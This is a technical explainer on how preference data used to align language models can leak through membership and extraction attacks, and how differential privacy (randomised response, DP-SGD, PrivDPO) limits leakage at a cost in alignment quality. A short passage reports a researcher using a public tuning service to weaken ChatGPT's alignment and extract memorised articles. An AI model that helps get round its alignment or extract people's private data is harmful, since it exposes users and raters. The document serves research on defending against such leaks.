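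Matching texts by meaning can overstate privacy leaks. The method also paired a question about Emily, who was 54 inches tall and had a brother, with a training example about Emily, who was 55 inches tall and had a sister. These differences hardly matter if the concern is that a competitor could copy valuable training data. But a generated message from a 29-year-old taking fluoxetine might score close to the woman's message while identifying nobody. A paraphrase that kept her age, drug, workplace and clinic, however, could expose her without repeating any of her sentences. A privacy test would therefore have to check whether the details that identify a person appear together in the output. It would also need to run the same matching on similar texts from outside the training data, because a capable model can write a typical question or worried message without having memorised one.

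The OLMo 2 experiment did not recover preference records. Barbero and colleagues searched for the model's fine-tuning data, not the 378,000 examples it had also trained on with DPO. They recovered mainly instructions and exercises, and the model reproduced an example more readily when similar ones appeared often in its training. This attack is therefore less likely to recover a one-off personal story.

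### Reinforcement learning can hide or uncover memories

Barbero and colleagues also found training questions, some word for word, in the output of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. This surprised them because the training rewards correct answers and gives no credit for reciting the questions. Yet after training, the model was more likely to generate many of the questions, and a few were about a million times more likely.

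They suggest how training on an answer $A$ could make a model memorise the question $Q$ as well. After one small training step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\log P(Q;\theta') \approx \log P(Q;\theta) + \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log P(A\mid Q;\theta)\big)^{\top}\nabla_\theta \log P(Q;\theta).$$

The last term is positive when the change that makes the answer more probable also tends to make the question more probable. This explanation is tentative, but it matters to users because their secrets are mostly in the prompt. A developer can't assume a prompt is safe just because training scores only the reply.

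Membership attacks based on probabilities still find little after reinforcement learning. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained a model this way on 640 prompts, including 64 test problems, and held back 64 other test problems. The model's probabilities barely distinguished the two groups, but it solved 17% of the problems it had trained on and 9% of the others, up from almost equal rates before training. With so few problems, the true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 16 percentage points. An auditor may therefore need to examine what a model can do as well as the probabilities it assigns to a text. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for similarities in a model's reasoning that reveal its training data, and tests this method on several publicly released models.

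Reinforcement learning can make a model leak more of the private data it memorized earlier, even when the reinforcement learning data contains none of it. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three models to answer about 1,000 harmless factual questions. Before and after this training, they tried to recover 200 email addresses of employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal emails became public during an investigation. DeepSeek-V3.1 revealed 31 of the addresses (15.5%) before the training and 74 (37%) after it. The smaller models revealed fewer addresses, but they also revealed more after training than before.

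To rule out lucky guesses, Zhang and Mireshghallah left out addresses that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name. They also tested 100 invented employees, and the models never produced the made-up addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused requests as often as before, so a check of refusals before release would have missed the change. However, their figures come from the point in training at which each model revealed the most, so they show the effect at its largest. They also tested only one kind of personal detail, from one collection, and used rewards from a program rather than a human rater.

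This result seems to contradict Pappu and colleagues, whose models reproduced fewer memorised examples after reinforcement learning. The difference is probably due to the rewards. Pappu and colleagues used a reward model that favoured certain kinds of code, which drew their model away from its earlier completions. Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded the recall of obscure facts, which probably also improved the recall of email addresses. A company that trains on feedback in one round and on factual accuracy in the next could therefore make the earlier feedback easier to extract, although nobody tested that sequence in these experiments.

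### Closed models and false alarms

Keeping a model's parameters secret does not fully prevent outsiders from extracting its training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher used OpenAI's public tuning service to weaken ChatGPT's alignment, and then recovered passages from New York Times articles. The articles came from earlier training, so the experiment shows that outsiders can extract memorised text from a closed model, though not that they can extract users' feedback.

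Cooper also warns against counting coincidental matches as leaks. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they conclude that a model has memorised a passage. Cooper criticises a prominent study of copyrighted books for counting matches of only five words, and for giving the model summaries that may have supplied some of the matching words.

The 50-token rule suits books better than personal data. An email address, a diagnosis or a rater's choice is much shorter, so the rule would miss the leaks that matter most. Comparing real people with invented ones, as in the Enron experiment, is a better safeguard against mistaking lucky guesses for leaks. If a model produces real people's details far more often than the matching details of invented people, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

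### How close the tests come to real feedback

The strongest result, PREMIA's 0.93 on Stack Exchange, didn't involve any individual rater, because votes from many users decided which answer was preferred. On IMDB, the preference was for positive reviews. Anthropic's public dataset comes closer to individual feedback because people chose between the answers, and both Yang and Jiang found signs of memorisation in models tuned on it. But the dataset doesn't link the choices to named people, so neither experiment could show that an attacker can build a profile of a rater. The Enron addresses belong to real people, but the models saw them in pre-training.

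None of these experiments recovered a private conversation or a rater's choice from a commercial chatbot. This is only weak reassurance, because outsiders have no list of the true training records to check their guesses against. Commercial models may have much larger feedback datasets than the test models, which according to Feng's analysis should make each record harder to detect. But the models themselves may also be larger, and larger models can generally memorise more.

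Companies could answer much of this question by testing their own models. Before training, a company could hold out a random sample of its feedback. It could also add conversations from invented users to the training data and hold out similar ones for comparison. After training, it could run membership, label and extraction attacks on both the included and the held-out data, and report how many training records the attacks correctly identify when they wrongly flag only one in a thousand held-out records. Given what happened with the Enron addresses, it should repeat the tests after every later round of training, and it should test the reward model too. The results would help a European regulator judge whether the model counts as anonymous. Training with differential privacy would also limit attacks that nobody has tried yet.

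## How can differential privacy hide one person's preference?

A developer who uses differential privacy adds a carefully chosen amount of random noise to limit each record's influence on the finished model. This limit holds no matter what an attacker tries or already knows.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, such as a company's feedback with and without the message about sertraline. A randomised training procedure $M$ has $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

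$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. Suppose that without the woman's record, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends her clinic by name. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, her record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%.

The second number, $\delta$, allows a small probability that the main limit fails. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) recommends keeping it below one divided by the number of records. With 1,000 records, a procedure that published one at random would satisfy the definition at $\delta = 1/1000$, even though it would reveal one person's entire record.

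### What ε promises

When $\delta$ is zero, the budget also limits what an attacker can learn. Jiang and colleagues show that seeing the result can multiply or divide the attacker's odds about a rater's choice by $e^{\varepsilon}$ at most. For an attacker who starts at even odds, this gives:

| ε | The odds change by a factor of at most | Highest confidence the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
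| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less. Still, a privacy budget of 8 guarantees almost no protection for a rater whose secret is which of two answers they chose.

The same budget can protect a long, unusual message. Suppose a model that never trained on the woman's message would have a one-in-a-billion chance of writing it out for a stranger. At $\varepsilon = 8$, training on it could raise that chance to about three in a million, plus $\delta$. Labels need a smaller budget because they are easy to guess.

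A model trained with differential privacy can still learn about groups. If feedback shows that members of a church nearly always prefer one answer, anyone who knows that a person belongs to it can guess that person's preference, even if they gave no feedback. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes the guarantee as a promise that any harm from the analysis could have happened without the person's data.

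Differential privacy does not stop staff from reading the stored records or thieves from copying them. Near and Darais warn that a leak of the raw data nullifies the guarantee.

In the central model of differential privacy, a trusted collector holds the true data and adds noise later. In the local model, people add noise to their own data before the collector receives it, so a thief or a curious employee finds only noisy data. But each person has to add enough noise to hide their own answer, so the total noise is much larger than in the central model. According to NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, Apple uses the local model to estimate how popular different emojis are, and gets useful results only for the most popular ones.

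### Randomised response

The simplest local method is older than computers on every desk. Warner proposed it in 1965, and it suits preference records well because a label has only two possible values. The rater's device reports her true choice with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite choice otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it tells the truth about 73% of the time and reverses the label about 27% of the time. A report of A is therefore $0.73/0.27 \approx 2.7$ times as likely from someone who prefers A as from someone who prefers B, which is exactly the limit that the definition sets. If the report leaks, the rater can plausibly say that the device reversed it.

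The collector can't tell which reports are false, but knows how many to expect. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 raters prefer answer A. On average, about 439 of them will report A truthfully, and 108 of the 400 who prefer B will report A because of the noise. The collector therefore sees A in about 54.6% of reports. If $s$ is the true share, the expected share of reports for A is $ps + (1-p)(1-s)$, and solving for $s$ gives

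$$\hat s = \frac{0.546 - 0.269}{0.731 - 0.269} \approx 0.60 .$$

This estimate is right on average but less precise than one based on true answers. With true answers, the standard error, or the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, would be $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/1000} \approx 0.015$. The noisy reports vary by about as much, but dividing by 0.462 more than doubles the error, to 0.034. The collector could be fairly confident that the true share is between 53% and 67%, instead of between 57% and 63%. Matching the precision of true answers would take about 4,800 raters instead of 1,000.

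The device must draw noise only once for each choice and repeat the same noisy answer whenever somebody asks about it. If it drew fresh noise each time, ten independent reports at $\varepsilon = 1$ would use a budget of 10, and the collector could take the majority answer to guess the true choice.

### Training on labels that may be false

A reward model trained on these reports uncorrected would underestimate how strongly people prefer one answer to another. An answer that leads by one point should win 73% of comparisons, but after the flips it wins only 61%, which looks like a lead of 0.43 points. A two-point lead looks like 0.74 points. Because the leads shrink by different proportions, the developer can't correct them by multiplying every score by the same number.

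*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* solves this for reward models by changing the loss, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do the same for DPO. Write $f = 1-p$ for the flip rate, $\tilde y_w$ for the answer that the report names as the winner, and $\tilde y_l$ for the other. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on one record, the corrected loss is

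$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-f)\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde y_w,\tilde y_l) - f\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde y_l,\tilde y_w)}{1-2f}.$$

The numerator takes the loss for the reported label and subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label. To see why this works, let $L$ be the loss that the true label would give and $L'$ the loss for the reverse. The report is true with probability $1-f$ and false with probability $f$, so the corrected loss averages

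$$\frac{(1-f)\big[(1-f)L - fL'\big] + f\big[(1-f)L' - fL\big]}{1-2f} = \frac{(1-f)^2 - f^2}{1-2f}\,L = L .$$

The two terms in $L'$ cancel, and $(1-f)^2 - f^2$ equals $1-2f$.

When the useful answer in the sertraline record leads by one point, the true label gives a loss of 0.31. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the corrected loss is −0.27 if the report is true and 1.90 if it is false. Weighted by their probabilities, 73% and 27%, these average to 0.31. The corrected loss is therefore badly wrong on each record but right on average over many records. The correction also makes every report count for more, which matters when some raters are hostile.

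Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. DPO with the corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as on clean labels, compared with 0.88 with the uncorrected loss.

The method needs the right flip rate, which the developer knows exactly when the noise is deliberate. Raters' careless mistakes are harder to correct for because the developer has to estimate their rate; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation. Honest disagreement needs no correction, since Bradley and Terry's model already allows for it. Treating all disagreement as error would make the reward model overconfident about what people want. As the flip rate approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the reports become uninformative.

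PrivDPO, a method from Jiang and colleagues, achieves a similar result by adding noise to the DPO gradient (the list of adjustments that would reduce the loss). Reversing a label changes this gradient along only one line, which the prompt and the two answers determine, so PrivDPO adds noise only along that line. Jiang and colleagues' criticism that randomised response biases DPO holds only without the correction. With it, the two methods produce the same two possible updates for a record, with the same probabilities.

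PrivDPO and randomised response differ in who sees the true labels and how they use the privacy budget. PrivDPO adds noise during training, so the developer holds the true labels, and each further pass over the data uses more of the budget. Under randomised response, the developer may never hold the true labels, and can train on the noisy ones repeatedly without using more of the budget. This follows from the post-processing rule, under which nothing anyone does with a private result can make it less private unless they go back to the original data. A developer who first fine-tunes on the chosen answers must therefore use the noisy labels for that stage too.

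### Adding noise to every training step

Nobody can flip a coin over a paragraph about pregnancy and still have a useful paragraph. To protect prompts and answers as well as labels, developers usually change the training algorithm. Ordinary training takes a batch of records, averages their gradients and moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Abadi and colleagues modified this into differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD:

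1. Pick a random batch, giving each record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each record separately. If it is longer than a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size $B$:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

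4. Move the parameters a step against $\tilde g$.
5. Record how much of the privacy budget the step has used, and stop before the total exceeds the limit.

Suppose $C = 1$, $\sigma = 4$ and the batch has 1,000 records. The woman's record can move the sum by at most 1, which is small compared with noise that has a standard deviation of 4 in that direction. If all 1,000 records push in the same direction, they can move the sum by 1,000. The model can therefore learn that people prefer useful medical advice to a refusal, while the noise hides what any one of them wrote.

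Clipping can distort the result even before noise is added. A label to which the model gave a low probability produces a longer gradient than one to which it gave a high probability, so clipping tends to weaken unusual opinions most. As a simple example, suppose that 80% of raters prefer A and the other 20% prefer B, and that the length of a label's gradient equals the probability the model gave to the opposite label. With a clipping limit of 0.5, training settles where the model predicts A 87.5% of the time. At that point, each label for A has a gradient of length 0.125, while each label for B has its gradient clipped from 0.875 to 0.5, so the two groups' total gradients balance. The model then predicts B only 12.5% of the time, although 20% of raters prefer it. A higher limit would avoid this but require more noise.

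Under the basic rule, the privacy budgets of individual training steps add up, so 10,000 steps at 0.01 each would total 100. This is far too pessimistic, partly because an observer doesn't know which batches included a given record. Abadi and colleagues developed a tighter method, the moments accountant, which tracks the whole distribution of possible privacy loss. Their example uses 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. For the same training and noise, the best earlier theorem gives $\varepsilon = 9.34$, while the moments accountant gives 1.26. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes later accountants that build on this work, so two published budgets may differ only because they use different accounting methods.

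DP-SGD is also very sensitive to its settings, such as the clipping limit and the learning rate. A developer who tries twenty combinations on the private data and releases the best model has used that data twenty times. The privacy budget should cover all the trials, or the developer should choose the settings on public data.

### Where to add the protection

A developer who uses RLHF has several places to put the noise, and each leaves something different exposed.

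| Where the noise goes | What it hides | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, before collection | Raters' choices, even from the collector | Prompts and answers |
| Labels, during training | Raters' choices, from people who see the models | Prompts, answers and the stored labels |
| Reward model only | Whole preference records, from people who see the models | Stored records, and private text used in other stages |
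| Every training stage | All the private training data, from people who see the models | Stored records |

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, protect every stage of training. They divide the private data into three parts and use one to fine-tune the model on sample answers, another to train the reward model, and the last to supply prompts for PPO. Each stage uses DP-SGD or a variant of it, with the same privacy budget. The total budget is no larger than that of a single stage if each person's data appears in only one part, but if someone's data appears in all three, basic composition adds the stages' budgets and the total triples.

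Wu and colleagues explain that the privacy proof would fail if they added noise only in the last stage, which produces the chatbot. The accountant's calculation relies on each step depending only on the records in its batch. But a reward model trained without noise carries information from all its preference records into every step of PPO, and the noise in those steps is only large enough to hide one prompt. The researchers also had to simplify PPO so that it trains on each batch once instead of the usual several times.

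Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, use the whole privacy budget to train the reward model. They keep a pre-trained network fixed and train only a final layer on top of it. Each gradient's length then has a known upper limit, so clipping rarely distorts the gradient. This is harder to arrange when training the language model itself. The unchanged language model then writes several answers to each request, and the private reward model picks the best. By the post-processing rule, this causes no further privacy loss, however many requests the system answers.

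This design is attractive when the preference records are the only private data. It avoids noisy updates to the language model, which can leave the model worse than it was before alignment. But the system must write several answers for every one it shows, and can never give an answer better than the best of them. A developer could avoid this by using the private reward model in ordinary PPO, but the PPO prompts would then need to be public or protected separately. InstructGPT's PPO prompts all came from customers, so a private reward model alone would not have protected them.

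### One record or one person?

So far the guarantee has covered one record. This is record-level privacy, and it suits a user who presses a thumbs button once. It is much weaker for someone who contributed 200 records, because an observer can combine them. If a procedure has budget $\varepsilon$ for one record and $\delta = 0$, then for two datasets that differ in $k$ records,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

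This is the group-privacy bound. It follows from changing the records one at a time, where each change multiplies the bound by $e^{\varepsilon}$. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which sounds strict, the total $\varepsilon$ for 200 records is 20. The guarantee then lets the odds change by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, which makes it useless. A nonzero $\delta$ also grows with the number of records.

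The bound describes the worst case, but even an ordinary observer could learn a lot. In the earlier invented example, 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals pick the answer that leans right. After seeing 200 true choices, 60% of them right-leaning, an observer who started at even odds would put the odds that the rater is conservative at about 11 million to 1. Randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$ for each label reduces this to a typical 31 to 1, which still leaves the observer 97% sure.

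User-level privacy counts everything one person contributed as a single unit. The datasets $D$ and $D'$ then differ in all of that person's records, or only in all of her labels if the prompts and answers are public. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* shows that randomised response works badly when user-level privacy is achieved by dividing the privacy budget among a person's records. To keep a total of $\varepsilon = 1$ over 200 labels, each label can use only 0.005. The device would then report the truth 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

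The paper's alternative is to average all of one person's gradients at each step and add noise to hide that average. Someone who contributed 200 records has no more influence than someone who contributed one. Averages over many choices also tend to vary less than single choices do, so after removing outliers, the procedure can hide one person's contribution with less noise. A simpler method is to cap the number of records from each person, which wastes data but keeps the total privacy budget small.

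Both measures require the developer to know which records come from the same rater. So the ID number that makes a rater easy to profile is also needed to protect her as a person. It can be a random number, and the developer can delete it after training, but it has to be accurate. A rater who works through two rented accounts would count as two people and get weaker protection than the developer promised.

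A preference record may also belong to two people, the prompt writer and the rater. The woman who asked about sertraline might have written thirty prompts that thirty different raters judged, while each rater also judged hundreds of other prompts. Grouping the data by rater would protect all of a rater's judgments together, but only one of the woman's records at a time. A developer who reports "user-level privacy" should therefore say whether "user" means the prompt writer or the rater. Near and Darais similarly note that two guarantees with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are not comparable if they protect different units.

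For the rater in Vienna with 2,000 labels, a record-level guarantee would be weak evidence that nobody can recover her choices from the model. European regulators ask whether anyone could extract data about a person, and a user-level guarantee is much better evidence on that question.

### Should the guarantee cover the prompt?

Label privacy suits prompts that are public or machine-written. It is easier to provide than privacy for a whole text, because a label is a single yes-or-no fact that a developer can hide with far less noise. PrivDPO doesn't need a separate gradient for each record, which makes large-scale training much more practical, since one such gradient takes up more than 100 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters.

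Label privacy does not protect users whose prompts are sensitive, so Cho and Sun protect the whole record. Their example is a message from a 35-year-old software engineer with early-onset Parkinson's disease. Even if label privacy hid the rater's choice perfectly, the model could still memorise the diagnosis from the prompt or from an answer that repeats it.

The right choice therefore depends on where the prompts came from. If a laboratory pays raters to compare answers to public questions about religion, it should protect all of each rater's labels together, preferably before they leave her device. If it trains on its users' conversations, the guarantee must cover everything each user wrote, in every stage that uses it. Raters who judge those conversations also need a separate guarantee for their labels, with its own privacy budget.

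## How much does differential privacy cost in alignment quality?

The noise that hides a rater's choice also hides some of what the developer wants to learn from it. More data can make up for the loss, so one way to measure it is to count the extra records a developer needs to reach the same quality as without the noise.

### What the theory predicts

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, worked out this price for randomised response, in which each rater's device reverses some labels before the developer sees them. They measure quality by the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With $n$ labels, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most about

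$$\frac{K}{(2p-1)^2\,n},\qquad 2p-1=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the device reports the true value. $K$ stands for everything else, such as the complexity of the reward model and how well the collected answers cover the good ones.

The square appears because the shortfall grows with the squared error in the reward model's scores. Correcting for the reversed labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ more than doubles random errors, which multiplies their squares by about 4.7. In effect, $n$ noisy labels are as useful as $(2p-1)^2 n$ true ones.

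| ε for each label | Noisy labels needed to match 1,000 true ones |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 401,000 |
| 0.5 | 16,700 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 1,080 |

Going from $\varepsilon = 1$ to $\varepsilon = 0.5$ therefore takes about 3.6 times as many labels. The paper's headline rate, $1/((e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2 n)$, would give seven times as many, because it leaves out the factor $e^{\varepsilon}+1$, which changes noticeably over this range. Wu, Thareja and colleagues also prove that when labels are made private before collection, no method can beat the headline rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors, given enough data.

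A developer who holds the true records and adds noise only while training the reward model gets much better terms. Cho and Sun bound the same kind of shortfall by a sum of two terms, leaving out logarithms:

$$\frac{\eta d}{n}+\frac{\eta d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features the reward model uses, and a larger $\eta$ lets the chatbot drift further from the reference model. The left-hand term is the quality lost because data is limited, and the right-hand term is the quality lost to privacy. Doubling the data halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter, because the developer adds noise to totals over many people instead of to each person's answer. With enough data, privacy reduces quality very little, whereas under randomised response the developer always needs more labels by the same factor.

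By this formula, the privacy term dominates only when $n$ is below about $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 100 records at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ with 32,000 records, the privacy term would be one eight-thousandth of the other. That ratio is too favorable to take literally, because the omitted constants and logarithms can be large and the proof assumes that people's preferences depend linearly on a fixed set of features. Cho and Sun show that their method is close to optimal in part of the range where privacy dominates, but only when $n$ also exceeds about $d/\varepsilon$. A reward model with 2,000 features could meet both conditions only at $\varepsilon$ below 0.0005. At realistic privacy budgets, the loss in alignment quality depends on the constants, which have to be measured by experiment.

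Their simulations suggest that where the developer adds the noise matters a great deal. With 1,000 records, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a strong penalty for drift, a private reward model left 43% of the possible improvement unrealised. Splitting the data between a private reward model and a private policy update left 106%, and DPO with DP-SGD left 480%, both worse than no alignment. But with only 100 records and a weak penalty, private DPO did better than the private reward model, because the final model was free to exploit the reward model's errors.

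### What the experiments found

In the first experiments on language models, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) protected whole records in every stage of RLHF and tested the method on GPT-2 models. Later researchers tried larger models or protected less of each record. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, replaced DP-SGD with a private version of AdamW, a common optimiser for language models. Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, trained a model on noisy labels, then used its judgements to improve the labels for the next round of training.

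The table gives results for one model from each experiment. Every experiment except Chen's used Anthropic's public preference data. "Accuracy" is how often a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so guessing gives 50%. A dash means the main comparison had no version without privacy.

| Experiment | Model | What is private | ε | Result | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
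| Wu, Thareja and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | Each label, before collection | 0.1, 0.5, 2 | Win rate 53.0%, 55.4%, 60.7% | 70.4%, using DPO |
| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO | Qwen2.5, 3B | Each label, during training | 0.5, 1 | Accuracy 59.4%, 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, DP-SGD | Qwen2.5, 3B | Whole record | 16 | Accuracy 55% | 64% |
| Cho and Sun | Gemma, 2B | Whole record | 0.5, 1, 2 | Reward model's accuracy 58.9%, 59.4%, 59.7% | – |
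| Chen and colleagues | Llama, 8B | Whole record | 1, 3, 10 | Average reward 1.49, 1.88, 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Teku and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, 0.8B | Each label | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | Wins or ties against DP-SGD 54.8%, 62.0%, 65.8% | – |

The results in the table don't provide a fair ranking of these methods, because whole-record privacy requires far more noise than label privacy at the same $\varepsilon$, and the results also use different measures.

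Jiang and colleagues give the cleanest estimate of how much quality is lost, because they trained the same models with and without privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, label privacy lowered accuracy by a little over one percentage point for Qwen and Llama and by 2.7 points for Pythia, an older model. At the stricter $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it lowered accuracy by between five and six points for all three. When GPT-4.1 compared written answers at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it preferred the private model's in 49% of cases for Qwen, 43% for Llama and 40% for Pythia, where 50% would mean no loss. Repeated runs vary by about a point, so the accuracy loss at $\varepsilon = 1$ is close to the smallest difference the experiment could detect.

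The theory makes this result less surprising. By the formula above, the labels on the dataset's 161,000 records are still equivalent to about 34,000 true labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 9,700 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

PrivDPO also beat randomised response without the correction for reversed labels, by 0.8 points for Qwen at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and by 3.3 at $\varepsilon = 1$. With the correction, the two methods make the same updates, so these figures measure the benefit of the correction. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the average gap between the scores of the two answers, on which PrivDPO typically did two or three times as well. This measure exaggerates the benefit, because uncorrected noise shrinks the gaps even when the model still ranks the answers correctly.

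Protecting the whole record reduced accuracy much more. DP-SGD lowered it from 64% to 55% even at $\varepsilon = 16$, and training took six times as long. Cho and Sun reached 59% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ by training only the last layer of a reward model, while their private versions of DPO and RLHF reached 52% and 53%. However, they scored the reward model by its rewards and the other two by the total probability the model gave each answer. Longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities, so a model can fail that test because people chose the longer answer. Their result shows that a reward model can learn something useful under strict whole-record privacy, but they didn't measure the quality of the answers that the complete system would pick. The reward model's accuracy hardly rose when they relaxed the privacy budget, which suggests that the frozen network limited it more than the noise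 did.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues had 38,821 training pairs, which by their formula were equivalent to about 97 true labels at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At that setting, the model did no better than before preference training (53.0% against 53.8%). At $\varepsilon = 2$ the pairs were equivalent to about 22,500 true labels, yet the model still trailed non-private DPO by almost ten points. Noise probably explains only part of that gap, because the private model was trained with PPO, with answers capped at 64 tokens, while the comparison model was trained with DPO. Running their own algorithm without noise would have shown how much of the gap came from noise.

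The results of Chen and colleagues are hard to trust. Their models scored lower at $\varepsilon = 1$ than at $\varepsilon = 0$, where nothing can be learned from the data. Llama did no better without privacy than at $\varepsilon = 3$. Some scores in the text differ from those in the table, and the paper gives two incompatible ways to calculate the privacy budget. The finding that AdamW beats DP-SGD is plausible, but these figures poorly support the claim that budgets between 2 and 5 are a good compromise.

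Teku and colleagues count ties as successes, which makes their method look better. In another of their comparisons, 9% to 18% of contests were ties. If 9% were ties here too, 54.8% "wins or ties" would mean 45.8% wins and 45.2% losses. DP-SGD also protected the prompts and answers, so part of their method's advantage comes from protecting less data.

### Do these budgets protect anyone?

A privacy budget of 0.5 or 1 gives a single label meaningful protection. At 0.5, an attacker who starts at even odds can reach at most 62% confidence. The DP-SGD experiment lost a lot of alignment quality for a weak guarantee, because its budget of 16 would let training raise the chance that a model writes out a particular message from one in a billion to nearly 1%.

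The trouble is that these guarantees cover one record, and most raters contribute many. If the developer accepts a small failure probability $\delta$, Teku and colleagues use a tighter rule than simple addition, which gives a rater with $k$ labels a total budget of about

$$k\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For 100 labels at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, simple addition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, and the tighter rule gives 5.8. At 5.8, an attacker's odds can still change by a factor of about 330.

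Dividing a fixed total of $\varepsilon = 1$ among a rater's labels wastes most of her work. If she gives 50 labels, about as many as a typical PRISM participant, together they are worth 0.005 of a true label by Wu and Thareja's formula. If the developer discarded 49 of them and used the whole privacy budget on the one left, that label would be worth 0.21, about 40 times as much. The tighter rule roughly halves this disadvantage. Under randomised response, then, a developer who wants to protect each rater, rather than each label, should ask many raters one question each, which is expensive if every new rater needs recruiting, training and an identity check.

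A trusted collector can avoid most of this waste by averaging each rater's gradients before adding noise. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* tested this approach on writing summaries and positive reviews, and found that it beat the simpler methods under the same privacy guarantee. Anthropic's public dataset has no rater IDs, so the experiments that used it could not measure how much protecting all of a person's data reduces quality.

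### Would the cost be lower for larger models?

The results for label privacy are somewhat encouraging. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the accuracy of Jiang's Qwen models rose from 59.4% with 3 billion parameters to 63.2% with 7 billion and about 65% with 14 and 32 billion. PrivDPO added almost nothing to the training time, and its noise doesn't grow with the number of parameters as DP-SGD's does. But Jiang and colleagues give no non-private scores for the larger models, which might have improved just as much without the noise. The rise shows that the method still works at 32 billion parameters, but not that privacy reduces accuracy less at that size.

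Chen and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that larger models withstand privacy noise better. They base it on Llama scoring higher than GPT-2 at every privacy budget, but Llama also scored higher without privacy noise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, Llama fell 0.38 points below its non-private score and GPT-2 fell 0.35.

The leading laboratories would have two advantages. They have far more feedback than these experiments used, which should help according to both theories, and their models are already capable before preference training. But they also train in many rounds, and each private round that reuses someone's data uses up more of that person's privacy budget. Whole-record privacy has a more basic obstacle, because storing a separate gradient for each record takes a lot of memory. Training a 3-billion-parameter model this way took more than 80 gigabytes of memory on each processor,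 and Jiang's larger models did not fit. Training only a small part of the model, as Cho and Sun did, avoids the memory problem but limits what the model can learn.

### Do refusals suffer more than helpfulness?

An average score can hide a loss of safety. Anthropic's public data mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about avoiding harm, and Jiang and colleagues report one accuracy for both. Their GPT-4.1 judge also assessed helpfulness and harmlessness together. A private model could therefore become slightly more helpful and noticeably worse at avoiding harm without its score changing.

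Label noise probably does more damage on rare topics, especially where raters disagree. Suppose that 320 of 32,000 records concern one kind of dangerous request, and the labels have a privacy budget of 0.5. Those 320 labels carry about as much information as 19 labels without noise, while the rest carry as much as 1,900. Whether 19 is enough depends on how much raters agree. If 90% of them prefer a refusal, about 191 of the 320 noisy labels will favour it. If only 60% do, the expected count is 168, and about one time in five the noise will produce a majority for the wrong answer. The model would probably still learn to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, but it would be much less reliable on requests where reasonable people differ, such as a question about how much of a medicine is dangerous.

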